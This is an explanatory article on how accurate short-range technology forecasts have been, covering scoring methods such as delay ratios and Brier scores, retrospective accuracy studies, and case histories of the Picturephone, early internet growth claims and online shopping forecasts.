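# Short-range forecasts of technologies that seemed about to arrive, and how they turned out

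## What is a short-range technology forecast, and how is one scored?

A technology forecast is a claim about what a technology will be able to do, when it will arrive, or how quickly people will take it up. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines it more broadly, to include the "invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of any useful machine, material, technique or process. Governments began to organise such work after the Second World War. In 1945 a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán surveyed wartime technology for the US Army Air Forces. The RAND Corporation, a research institute created to assist the Air Force, then developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of one another's answers and revise their own.

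Much of this early work looked far ahead. A 1964 RAND exercise, for example, asked for breakthroughs feasible within 50 years. Short-range forecasting concerns visibly imminent technologies, which have a working demonstration or steady measured progress behind them and which informed people expect to be in use within a few years. Past examples include the internet, the mobile phone, genome sequencing, driverless cars and online university courses, and more capable AI is a current one. A short horizon means up to about five years between a forecast and the date it names. Usage varies. Clemson University's *Is specific technological progress predictable?*, a set of lecture notes on the historian David Nye, uses "forecasting" for improvements to existing technology less than ten years out and "projection" for new models less than three years out.

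A demonstration alone does not make a technology imminent. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, showed two-way video telephony to the press on 9 April 1930, as *The Picturephone System* (1971) recounts. AT&T first offered it to ordinary offices and homes forty years later.

### Capability, adoption and impact

A capability forecast is about what a technology will be able to do. An adoption forecast is about how many people or firms will use it by a given date. An impact forecast is about what its use will change, such as jobs, health or institutions. AT&T made all three kinds of forecast about video calling within a year or so, and they turned out very differently.

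In mid-1969, *The Picture of the Future*, a special issue of Bell Labs' magazine, presented the Picturephone, a desk set with a camera and a screen about five inches across. It forecast that commercial service would start in mid-1970. AT&T launched the service on 1 July 1970, according to NYU's *The Picturephone Mod II*. The set worked and service began when predicted, so this was accurate as a capability forecast.

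According to *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* in Invention & Technology, company officials also expected 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets. At $160 a month, sales in the larger Chicago market peaked at 453, and AT&T gave up in 1973, so the adoption forecast for 1975 failed badly. The count also depends on whether it measures sets or paying customers. In *The Perils Of Market Research*, Utley quotes a March 1972 speech in which Julius Molnar, a senior Bell Labs executive, reported 30 sets in service in Pittsburgh but only eight paying customers.

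Molnar also made the impact forecast. In 1969 he wrote that before the end of the century Picturephone would displace the existing means of communication, make many trips unnecessary and reduce the need for dense cities. His forecast covered thirty years, far too long to count as short-range, but AT&T withdrew the product three years into that period.

Noll, in *Anatomy of a failure*, called the video telephone's technology "an impressive success" and thought the product failed because most customers had little need to see the person they were talking to, not because of its engineering or price. Bell Labs had seen encouraging signs, including a trial with 41 sets in Westinghouse's offices, whose users it described as enthusiastic. But Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, found that even a successful field trial does not predict that a technology will spread.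 Elton also described how technical experts in the late 1970s expected electronic mail to beat the fax machine comfortably, since it needed far fewer bits to send a page of text. Offices took up fax faster, probably, Elton thought, because of matters like incompatible standards and the training of operators.

Elton also distinguished a single product from its class. A class fails only if every member fails, so a forecast about Picturephone was always riskier than one about video calling. *Prospects for video telephony*, a reply to Noll's article, argued that he had overstated the failure and that people at home would use video mainly for routine social calls. The reply has proved more accurate about video calling as a class. *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* (Young, 2020) described FaceTime, Skype and Zoom as easily accessible. Gizmodo's *A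 Brief History of the Videophone That Almost Was* points out that video calling arrived in computers and mobile phones rather than as a separate appliance. AT&T's adoption forecast was therefore wrong about Picturephone and, if read generously as a forecast about video calling, decades too early.

### Measuring lateness

The National Research Council doubts that forecasts should be judged by their accuracy. It considers a forecast successful if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. That is a fair standard for a planner, but anyone deciding how much to trust the next forecast needs to know how accurate earlier ones were.

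The simplest measure for a forecast with a date is the delay ratio, which is the time the event took divided by the time the forecaster said it would take. Suppose an engineer says in 2000 that a product will be on sale in four years, and it goes on sale in 2012. The delay ratio is 12 divided by 4, or 3. A ratio of 1 means the event came exactly on time, and a ratio below 1 means it came early.

An event that has still not happened has no final ratio, only a minimum. If the product is still not on sale in 2014, the ratio is at least 14 divided by 4, or 3.5, and it rises every year. AT&T's forecast of a million sets by 1980, made in 1970, can serve as a real case if one reads it as a forecast about videophones in general. In April 1992 Ackerman, Chen and colleagues (1992), in *The Videophone*, reported that such telephones had still not achieved widespread popularity. If that meant fewer than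 a million in use, a ten-year forecast remained unmet after 22 years, and its ratio stood at 2.2 or more. (For Picturephone itself no ratio makes sense after 1973. The event could no longer happen, and a scorer should count a plain miss.)

It is tempting to leave unfinished events out of an average because they have no exact number. Here are five invented forecasts, each of four years:

| Forecast | Time the event took | Delay ratio |
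|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 0.75 |
| B | 4 years | 1 |
| C | 6 years | 1.5 |
| D | 12 years | 3 |
| E | not yet happened after 14 years | at least 3.5 |

The median, the middle value, is 1.5, and it will stay there however late E is. Dropping E lowers the median to 1.25 and makes the forecasters look better than they were. The median is also safer than the mean, because the mean gives late events more weight than proportionally early ones. An event that takes half the forecast time has a ratio of 0.5, and one that takes double has a ratio of 2. The two errors are equal in proportion, but the mean ratio is 1.25, which looks like a tendency to be late.

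Scoring recent forecasts can also introduce a bias. Two years after a batch of four-year forecasts is made, any of the predicted events that have happened came early. Anyone who scores only those will find every ratio below 1 and conclude that the forecasters were too cautious, even though most of the batch may still turn out late.

### Scoring probabilities

Many forecasters give a probability instead of a single date, such as a 10% chance that an event happens by the end of next year. One such forecast can hardly be right or wrong, so it takes a long series to judge a forecaster. The usual first check is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen.

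The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, puts a number on each forecast. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out the arithmetic. Write the probability as a number between 0 and 1. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Subtract one from the other and square the result:

(probability − outcome)²

A forecaster who gave a 10% chance to an event that then occurred scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. If the event had not occurred, the score would have been (0.1 − 0)², or 0.01. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst possible. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

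If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 10% chance and one occurs, the average squared error is 0.09. If three occur, it is 0.25, the same score the forecaster would have got by saying 50% every time. Some authors use Brier's original formula, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and so doubles every figure. Saying 50% every time then scores 0.5, so a reader comparing two studies has to check which version each one used.

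Squaring the error avoids a flaw in simpler rules, which can reward forecasters for exaggerating. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, gives the example of a score equal to the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct outcome. Someone who believes in an 80% chance would expect 0.68 points from saying 80% (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2) and 0.8 points from saying 100%. Under the Brier score, the same person expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 80% and 0.20 for saying 100%, so they expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

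The logarithmic score is also proper, but it can rank the same forecasters differently from the Brier score. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the example of a football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster gave 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The 50% forecaster does slightly better on the Brier score, which depends partly on how the remaining probability was spread. The 55% forecaster does better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who put 0% on an event that occurs. Small differences between forecasters may therefore reflect the choice of scoring rule.

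### What to compare a score with

If only one in ten events of a given kind happens, anyone who knows this can score 0.09 by forecasting 10% each time, so a score that low isn't necessarily impressive. The base rate is how often events or forecasts of a given kind have come true in the past, and the reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate it. The Brier skill score compares a forecaster with a reference forecast by dividing the forecaster's score by the reference forecast's score and subtracting the result from 1. Zero means no improvement on the reference, and a negative number means the forecaster did worse.

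For quantities such as prices, numbers of users or scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to test AI systems), two baseline forecasts need no expertise. The no-change forecast is that the quantity will stay where it is. Trend extrapolation continues a measured past rate of change. If a service had 2 million users last year and has 3 million now, the no-change forecast for next year is 3 million, and the trend forecast adds another million to give 4 million. If an expert predicts 6 million and the outcome is 4.2 million, the expert was right about the growth but missed by 1.8 million, compared with 1.2 million for the no-change forecast and 0.2 million for the trend forecast.

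Extrapolating a trend requires choosing how to measure its growth. A service that went from 2 million to 3 million users in a year grew by a million users, or by 50%. Continuing the trend for another year gives 4 million users by the first measure and 4.5 million by the second, but after five years the forecasts are 8 million and almost 23 million. A fair test therefore uses a measure chosen before anyone knows the result. According to the National Research Council, extrapolation works only while the forces behind the trend persist, and adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve that flattens as the market fills up.

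### When the wording decides the verdict

This arithmetic doesn't help if people cannot agree on whether the event happened. "Self-driving" is the standard example. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a list of dated predictions at the start of 2018 and has marked them every January since, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. In an online discussion of that post, *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, readers argued about what he had predicted. One commenter insisted that the forecast had always concerned Level 5, the engineers' term for a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. Another quoted Brooks as saying that in 2018 "self-driving" had meant a car that went where its passengers told it to with no further human control. Brooks said this implied Level 4, which allows a car to be limited to certain areas or conditions, and that the common understanding had changed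 since then. The first commenter similarly complained that people now accept as self-driving a service whose staff can step in remotely.

Suppose someone had said in 2018, "We will have self-driving cars by 2023." A scorer who accepts a taxi with nobody at the wheel in part of one city would mark this correct. A scorer who counts remote help as human control, or one who requires Level 5 automation, would mark it wrong. For the same car, the delay ratio is below 1 under the first standard and still rising under the other two.

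A countable test leaves less room for argument about whether a forecast came true. Brooks also predicted that 50 major US cities would not have driverless taxi services before 2028. A scorer can count cities, though "major" and "driverless" still need definitions. Because the forecast sets no date by which the services must arrive, it can fail only if they arrive early, and it has no delay ratio. Older forecasts are seldom even this precise. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than the rest, and each interpretation lets a scorer who knows the outcome be lenient or harsh.

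### Two rival expectations

Many people believe that near-term forecasts predict technologies too early. *Technology forecasting*, from the engineers' professional association IEEE, lists overestimating near-term progress and underestimating long-term change among the field's systematic biases. The same idea underlies Amara's law, the saying that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It also underlies the consulting firm Gartner's hype cycle, a curve in which expectations become inflated, collapse and then partly recover. If this belief is correct, delay ratios should cluster above 1, and events that forecasters gave an 80% chance should happen clearly less than 80% of the time.

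The rival belief is that insiders miss what is about to happen. According to the National Research Council, early forecasters of the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet misjudged the market because they did not imagine how falling prices and growing networks of users would combine. If insiders do tend to miss such changes, delay ratios should be below 1, adoption should exceed forecasts, and events that experts rated at 10% should happen more often than that.

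AT&T overestimated demand for one technology while underestimating it for another. In the autumn of 1971, while its Picturephone was failing in Pittsburgh, the company received a marketing study with the conclusion that there was "no market for mobile phones at any price", according to the account Utley quotes. Forecasts in general may not lean in either direction. Fye and colleagues found that they were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it.

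## How often do short-range technology forecasts come true?

To reach their conclusion about timing, Fye and colleagues collected technology forecasts from published documents and checked what had happened since. They counted a forecast as a success if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the stated date. A four-year forecast had about 14 months' leeway each way, and a ten-year forecast had three years. A successful forecast therefore has a delay ratio between 0.7 and 1.3.

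*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports, in a review of earlier accuracy studies, that between 38% and 39% of the forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded. The rate was almost the same for forecasts of one to five years as for those of six to ten, but it fell to 14% beyond ten years. About six in ten of the forecasts looking up to ten years ahead failed because the event came too early, too late or not at all.

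A low success rate sounds worse than it is for the shortest forecasts, because they have very little room for error. An eight-month delay is enough to make a two-year forecast count as a failure, but not a five-year one. Most people who relied on the two-year forecast would probably forgive the delay.

### Forecasts from published documents

Fye and colleagues recorded nine attributes of each forecast, and only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as continuing a measured trend, gave the most accurate forecasts. Asking experts produced the most forecasts of events that had happened at some point. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

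Asking whether a technology arrived is an easier test than asking when, because it has no deadline. An expert who said in 1990 that a device would exist by 1995 counts as right even if it appeared in 2008. Expert judgment and trend extrapolation also tend to be used for different events. A forecaster can extrapolate only what people already measure, and such things may be easier to predict by any method. Testing both methods on the same questions would therefore give stronger evidence than this finding does.

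The even split between early and late events may also leave out events that never happened. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a later study by one of the 2013 paper's co-authors, defines the timing error as the gap between the forecast date and the date when the event occurred, so an event that never occurred has no timing error. If the 2013 paper used the same definition, including those events would show that its forecasts were too optimistic more often than too pessimistic.

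The paper grew out of work for the US Department of Defense by the Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of the analytics firm Bryce. The first round verified about 300 forecasts. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger second round in 2012. Analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents from universities, companies and governments. Of these, 2,092 were specific enough to assess, and the analysts could establish the outcome of 1,055.

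Six of the eight forecasting methods in that sample did significantly better than a random guess. Forecasts based on numerical trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than medium- and long-term ones. The analysts also tried to predict from a forecast's attributes whether it would come true, but could not build a model that worked. Beating a random guess is a low bar, and it doesn't show that a method would beat the no-change forecast.

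The 2018 study complicates the finding about forecast horizons. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts, so it chose documents that looked ahead ten years or more. Mullins scored 435 forecasts from 16 of them, on subjects that included population and the economy as well as technology, and 152 (35%) succeeded with the same 30% margin. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) succeeded, almost the same as the short-range rate in the first study. Within the 2018 study, longer forecasts also did no worse than shorter ones, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that.

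Long-range forecasts did much better here than the 14% in the earlier study. Open Philanthropy had picked documents partly for their analytical rigour, which may have helped. The proportional margin also helps long forecasts, since a 20-year forecast counts as correct if the event falls anywhere in a 12-year window. It seems safe to say that errors measured in years grow with the horizon, but it is much less clear whether errors measured as a proportion of the horizon also grow.

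In the 2018 figures, expert forecasts succeeded 16% of the time and quantitative trend analysis 48%, but the forecasts came from so few documents that it is hard to separate the effect of the method from the quality of the particular report. Nearly all of the 61 expert forecasts came from the RAND exercise of 1964, and some of those were very odd. For example, the RAND panel expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. The 80 trend forecasts came from only three documents, and their success rates varied widely. NASA's *Outlook for Space* got 19 out of 28 right, and a United Nations report on agriculture got two out of ten.

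### Japan's expert surveys

Since 1971, Japan has used the Delphi method to survey experts roughly every five years about the next thirty years of science and technology. Yokoo (2011) reports in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that panels of specialists reviewed the first five surveys and judged that about 70% of the topics had come true at least in part. The panels did not compare expected dates with actual ones, so this figure does not show how many topics came true on time. Topics that respondents had expected early came true more often than the rest, which is the closest these surveys come to a short-range result.

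Most of the 70% consists of partial successes. Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the position roughly two decades after each survey:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 2nd (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 3rd (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 4th (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
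| 5th (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of forecasts that came true at least partly rose from 64% in the first survey to 68% in the fifth, but the share that came true fully fell from 28% to 10%. This doesn't necessarily mean the experts became worse at forecasting, because later surveys covered many more topics, including more fundamental science, so the questions may have become harder.

Some individual forecasts were far too early and others far too late. Respondents kept expecting a way to prevent cancer from spreading through the body, but the predicted date got later with each survey. Respondents to the 1992 survey expected an HIV vaccine by 2003. Experts who answered the sixth survey, just before February 1997, thought cloning livestock from an ordinary body cell would become possible in 2015, but scientists announced Dolly the sheep that February. Yokoo partly blames the Delphi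 method, because it reports the median answer, which hides the views of the few respondents who see a breakthrough coming.

A 2026 study found much lower accuracy for transport forecasts. HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation* reports an accuracy of about 25%, based on 647 observations on 167 topics from the Japanese surveys of 1992, 1997 and 2001. Transport had also done badly in Yokoo's account, so part of the gap between 25% and 70% reflects the choice of field.

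The same researchers found that accuracy fell slightly between the first and second rounds of the surveys, from 26.4% to 23.4%, although the second round is meant to improve the answers.

They also found that forecasts were least accurate for technologies in the middle of their development, when they were first being put to practical use or improved. Forecasts about early research and the later spread of established technologies were much more accurate. Alexey Sukharev, one of the researchers, suggests that technologies at the middle stage often fail for economic reasons, and that experts find it hard to tell which of several similar solutions will win, such as batteries or hydrogen fuel cells in cars. Technologies that seem about to arrive are mostly at this stage. If the finding holds outside transport, the arrival of a technology that already has a working demonstration may be harder to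 forecast than one would expect.

### Computing and other fields

Forecasts about computing have done better than others in almost every study that makes the comparison. The clearest case is a set of long-range forecasts from 1967, when Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002) found in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications had come true in time, compared with below about 50% in each of the other fields.

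*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright scored the forecasts. Eight people with scientific backgrounds rated each one from 1, for a remarkable prediction that came true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 of the 100 forecasts averaged 2 or lower, which counted as correct. Forecasts about the business use of computers and satellite broadcasts received at home scored well, while those about human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives scored near the bottom. Hines, a futurist and former colleague of Albright's, later graded the list himself and got much the same result.

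Fewer than half of the 100 innovations on Kahn and Wiener's main list came true, although they had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. That statement could be read loosely, but as Muehlhauser points out, they also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations odds of up to about 83%, so those on the main list should have had an even better chance.

Albright thought forecasts about computing did well because the trends were already visible in 1967. Components were steadily becoming cheaper and more capable, which made new uses affordable, and those uses paid for further improvement. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, though they could not explain why from their data.

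Kott and Perconti found a similar divide in military technology. They took 81 statements about the year 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an intelligence officer, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score them. Accuracy was high overall, but it differed sharply between technologies for gathering and processing information and those meant to have physical effects. The scoring was fairly generous, since judges could give partial credit and a technology counted if someone anywhere in the world had a fully tested system, had put it on sale or was using it experimentally. The scores therefore measure capability and are little guide to adoption.

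In Japan, too, information and communications had a high rate of full realisation, while transport and energy had low rates. Yokoo's explanation of the failures suggests one reason for caution about computing, which is that a rival technology was more often the cause there than in other fields. The 1992 survey included a forecast that an international network of ISDN lines, a digital form of telephone connection, would reach almost every country by 2004, but another technology supplied the connections instead. A forecaster can be right that a need will be met but wrong about which product will meet it, and that difference matters to anyone who invests in the product.

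### Collections of "almost here" claims

The studies so far mostly used official reports and organised surveys. Forecasts in magazine articles and company announcements are different, and usually claim that a promising technology will matter soon. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) checked 40 of these, taken from the lists of ten emerging technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* published in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. The magazine said these technologies would "soon have a profound impact on the economy and on how we live".

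Funk measured impact by the size of each technology's market, mostly in 2015. Four had sales above $10 billion: data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. Another eight had between $1 billion and $10 billion, seven had between $100 million and $1 billion, and 14 had less than $100 million. He found the remaining seven too vague to score. Of the other 33, 12% reached $10 billion and 36% reached at least $1 billion. The magazine hadn't specified a market size or a date, so the success rate depends heavily on the threshold Funk chose, and also on the year he measured. Natural language processing, one of the 2001 choices, had a market of between $1 billion and $5 billion when he measured it, seven years before ChatGPT.

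He also listed eight technologies that the magazine had missed and that had sales above $10 billion by 2015, including smartphones, cloud computing and tablets. He found them by searching the business press for technologies that had already succeeded, so the list does not give a rate. Still, the magazine's only choice related to smartphones in those years was cell-phone viruses. Funk blames an excessive interest in university science. The technologies that became large businesses came mostly from companies combining and improving products.

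Slate's *When Is That Breakthrough Technology Coming?* (2017) collected 81 claims from articles and press releases, nearly all of them that something was "five to 10 years" away. The magazine wanted to show that the phrase is a safe way of sounding precise. It gave no overall score, and could not have given a fair one at the time because many of the claims were only a year or two old.

Some of the older forecasts on the list had clearly failed. In 1998 one businessman told the *New York Post* that within five or ten years people would order all their groceries online. According to another entry, online orders made up about 2% of grocery sales in 2015. Other forecasts were too cautious. In 2007 Alan Mulally, then head of Ford, expected plug-in hybrids to reach showrooms in five to ten years, but General Motors began selling one in 2010. In May 2017 the computer scientist Dave Churchill said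 it would take five to ten years for an AI system to beat a top professional at the video game *StarCraft*. He added that experts on the board game Go would have said the same a month before AlphaGo. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a *StarCraft* professional in December 2018.

Slate's main observation was that forecasters confuse inventing a device with getting most people to use it. Virtual reality headsets had arrived, as many had predicted, but at about $360 each they were too expensive for most households. Much older forecasts have the same weakness. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and expertise in the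 subject made no difference to accuracy.

Forecasts of when cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, would go on sale show how a collection of predictions can lean towards optimism because of who publishes them. Many of the public forecasts came from companies in the industry, and their dates have generally proved too early. An early date helps these companies attract money and staff. People who think the product is impossible, or who have no idea when it will arrive, seldom publish a date. A high failure rate among published predictions is therefore good evidence about company announcements, but much weaker evidence about what informed people as a whole believed.

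### Why the rates differ so much

A forecaster's measured accuracy can depend more on the judge than on the forecasts. Supporters of the inventor Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". The blogger Dan Luu checked the same list and put the accuracy at 7%. Careful statistics can't make up for a disagreement that large between scorers. Writing the scoring rules in advance helps, and so does using several independent judges, as Albright did. But Albright's judges still differed greatly over how many forecasts had come true, and they agreed least on the loosely worded ones.

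A success rate also depends on how hard the forecasts were. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% by Luu's count because he mostly bet against other people's rash predictions. A forecaster could likewise score close to 100% by predicting every year that fusion power will not supply the grid the following January. None of the success rates above adjusts for difficulty, which would require knowing how likely each event seemed to informed people at the time, and hardly anyone wrote that down. Muehlhauser makes this complaint about the 1967 list.

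Deadlines have a similar effect. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes forecasts for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It marked this as a miss in 2024, but the prediction came true soon afterwards. The report's editors defend the strict deadline by arguing that forecasts must be able to fail on timing. A looser rule would have counted this one as a slightly late success. The IEEE Computer Society's *Technology Predictions Scorecard* (2024) is looser. Its committee gives each technology a letter grade in January, then meets again later in the year to grade its own performance.

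Many forecasts are never counted. The Tauri analysts could not determine what had happened to about half of the forecasts they considered assessable, and Mullins could not do so, or ran out of time, for 43%. Events that happened are usually easier to find records of than events that didn't, so the missing forecasts may well have failed more often than the rest. Vague forecasts are dropped even earlier because nobody can mark them wrong, though they may have influenced many decisions.

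The studies differ too much to average. For a dated forecast in a serious document, looking up to ten years ahead, the best available base rate is the roughly 38% found by Fye and colleagues. That is the rate at which forecast events happened within a fairly narrow window of time, and the chance that an event happens eventually is higher. Forecasts about computing deserve somewhat more trust, and claims by people with something to sell deserve less. How much less is uncertain, because nobody has scored a sample of such claims free of the selection problems above.

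Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that existing retrospective studies shared many limitations. It concluded that the ideal would be to collect forecasts made by different methods and wait for the results. This takes at least ten years for long-range forecasts, but the wait is manageable for short-range ones, and forecasting tournaments about AI have already begun to produce results.

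## How well were the internet and the mobile phone forecast?

Around 1995 it became clear to the general public that the internet was about to arrive. The US National Science Foundation had paid for its backbone, the long-distance links between regional networks, until the end of 1994, when private companies took over. Over the next five years, forecasters were first too pessimistic and then too optimistic. In 1995 two well-informed sceptics expected the internet to disappoint or break down. By 1999 market researchers and telephone executives were predicting much faster growth than occurred.

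### Two sceptics in 1995

Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist who had used computer networks for years, wrote a column headlined "The Internet? Bah!" in *Newsweek* of 27 February 1995. In it he mocked the idea that people would soon work from home or buy books, newspapers and airline tickets online. In his book *Silicon Snake Oil*, published a few weeks later, he doubted that his telephone would merge with his computer and expected video on demand to "remain a dream". Amazon began selling books online that year, and Alaska Airlines was selling tickets online by the end of it, according to The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, ‘Newsweek’ takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017). In 2010 Stoll called the column a "howler".

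Stoll was wrong about what the internet would be able to do, and some of his claims failed within months. He did better on how much business it would attract. Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet records him asking why his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the entire internet in a month. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Provides Data on Fast-Growing Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2020), online sales were only 0.6% of American retail sales at the end of 1999. If Stoll meant that people would still do nearly all their shopping in shops five years later, he was right. The online share reached 16.1% in the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic had closed many shops.

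Stoll named no dates, so his forecasts have no delay ratio. His main mistake was to treat temporary obstacles as permanent. He wrote that the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople. Companies solved the payment problem within a few years, and customers turned out not to mind the lack of salespeople.

Robert Metcalfe, who developed the Ethernet system for linking computers, predicted in an *InfoWorld* column in December 1995 that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse", as quoted by Elon University. He promised to eat the column if he was wrong, and did so in April 1997 in front of about 1,000 people at a conference on the World Wide Web.

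Metcalfe (1997), in *Eating My Collapse Column*, explained that he had been waiting for a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lost a billion user-hours. In the worst outage of 1996, at the internet provider AOL in August, they lost 118 million, about 12% of that. The original column seems not to have set a threshold, but no reasonable definition of a collapse would fit what happened in 1996.

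Metcalfe had some reason to worry about the strain. Backbone traffic grew by about 1,000% a year in 1995 and 1996, or more than a hundredfold over the two years, according to a careful study that *Growth in the "New Economy"* cites. Network engineers later recalled that growth slowed sharply in 1997, partly because equipment makers and local telephone companies could not supply capacity fast enough. The capacity shortage Metcalfe feared was real, but it led to slower growth and sluggish connections, and the network survived.

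### Counting users and measuring traffic

In April 1998, Margherio, Henry and colleagues reported in *The Emerging Digital Economy*, published by the US Department of Commerce, that about 100 million people were using the internet and that some experts expected a billion by 2005. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, later put the 2005 total at just over a billion, so the experts' forecast of a tenfold rise in seven years was almost exactly right.

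The report also relayed an expectation that several hundred satellites would bring fast connections to people everywhere on Earth by 2002. No such network existed by then. SpaceX opened Starlink to customers in late 2020, at first only in some places. The forecast looked four years ahead, so the delay ratio is at least 5.5.

The bad statistic was that internet traffic was "doubling every 100 days", or growing more than twelvefold a year. Margherio and colleagues attributed it to UUNET, one of the largest backbone companies. Reed Hundt, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999, which means about sixteenfold growth a year.

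Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratories, checked the claim that traffic was doubling every three or four months against the records he and his colleague Kerry Coffman could find. In *Internet growth*, he concluded that American backbone traffic had roughly doubled each year since early 1997, as it had in the early 1990s. He used "doubling" loosely, for growth of 70% to 150% a year. Traffic had doubled every three or four months for a short period in 1995 and 1996, and people kept repeating the figure after it was no longer true.

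Odlyzko also showed that the popular figure could not have held over a longer period. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17-million-fold. Even with 500 million users, a generous estimate, each would have averaged about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users at the time had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and they were online for less than an hour a day.

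An error in a growth rate compounds every year. A forecaster who believed that internet traffic doubled every 100 days would have overestimated it about sixfold after one year and about 1,500-fold after four. Although wrong about the speed, the forecaster would still have been right that the internet was growing faster than any other communications service.

The Swiss academic network, SWITCH, provides a partial test of whether a lack of capacity kept traffic from more than doubling each year. From May 1996 to February 2001, traffic from the United States on its transatlantic link grew at a steady 88% a year, while capacity grew by 165% a year. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of the badly congested link in December 1998, traffic growth sped up briefly and then returned to its usual rate. This is only one link, but Odlyzko found the same tendency elsewhere.

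In 2010 Odlyzko gathered recollections of the period, which he reported in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list of network operators. People who had joined the industry late, or who worked for small providers, had tended to believe the claim about traffic growth, and some had seen their own traffic grow that fast. Engineers with long experience at large networks had been sure by the late 1990s that it was false, but they did not say so publicly. Several felt that speaking out would be disloyal to a small profession. The claim was also useful in arguments over budgets, because a request for new equipment gets little scrutiny when demand is growing very fast.

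At the end of 2000, the managers of AT&T's internet service were telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year, while the company's researchers estimated that it doubled. Odlyzko persuaded the managers that the lower figure was right. To his surprise, many of them were disappointed, because the managers had been asking for more resources on the grounds that AT&T was losing market share. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so if the whole internet was only doubling, the company was gaining share quickly.

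Odlyzko and Coffman suggested their own rule, that data traffic naturally grows by about 100% a year. It held for longer than UUNET's, but it eventually failed too. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) measured traffic at internet exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and found growth of 23.4% in 2023 and 16.9% in 2024. The internet company Cloudflare reported almost the same rates.

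### Online shopping

Early forecasts of online retail sales were much too low, and later ones were much too high. In 1997 private analysts thought American online retail sales could reach $7 billion by 2000. Henry, Cooke and colleagues reported in the Commerce Department's *The Emerging Digital Economy II* (1999) that sales had probably passed that level in 1998. If so, sales reached $7 billion in about one year rather than the three the analysts had allowed, a delay ratio of roughly a third.

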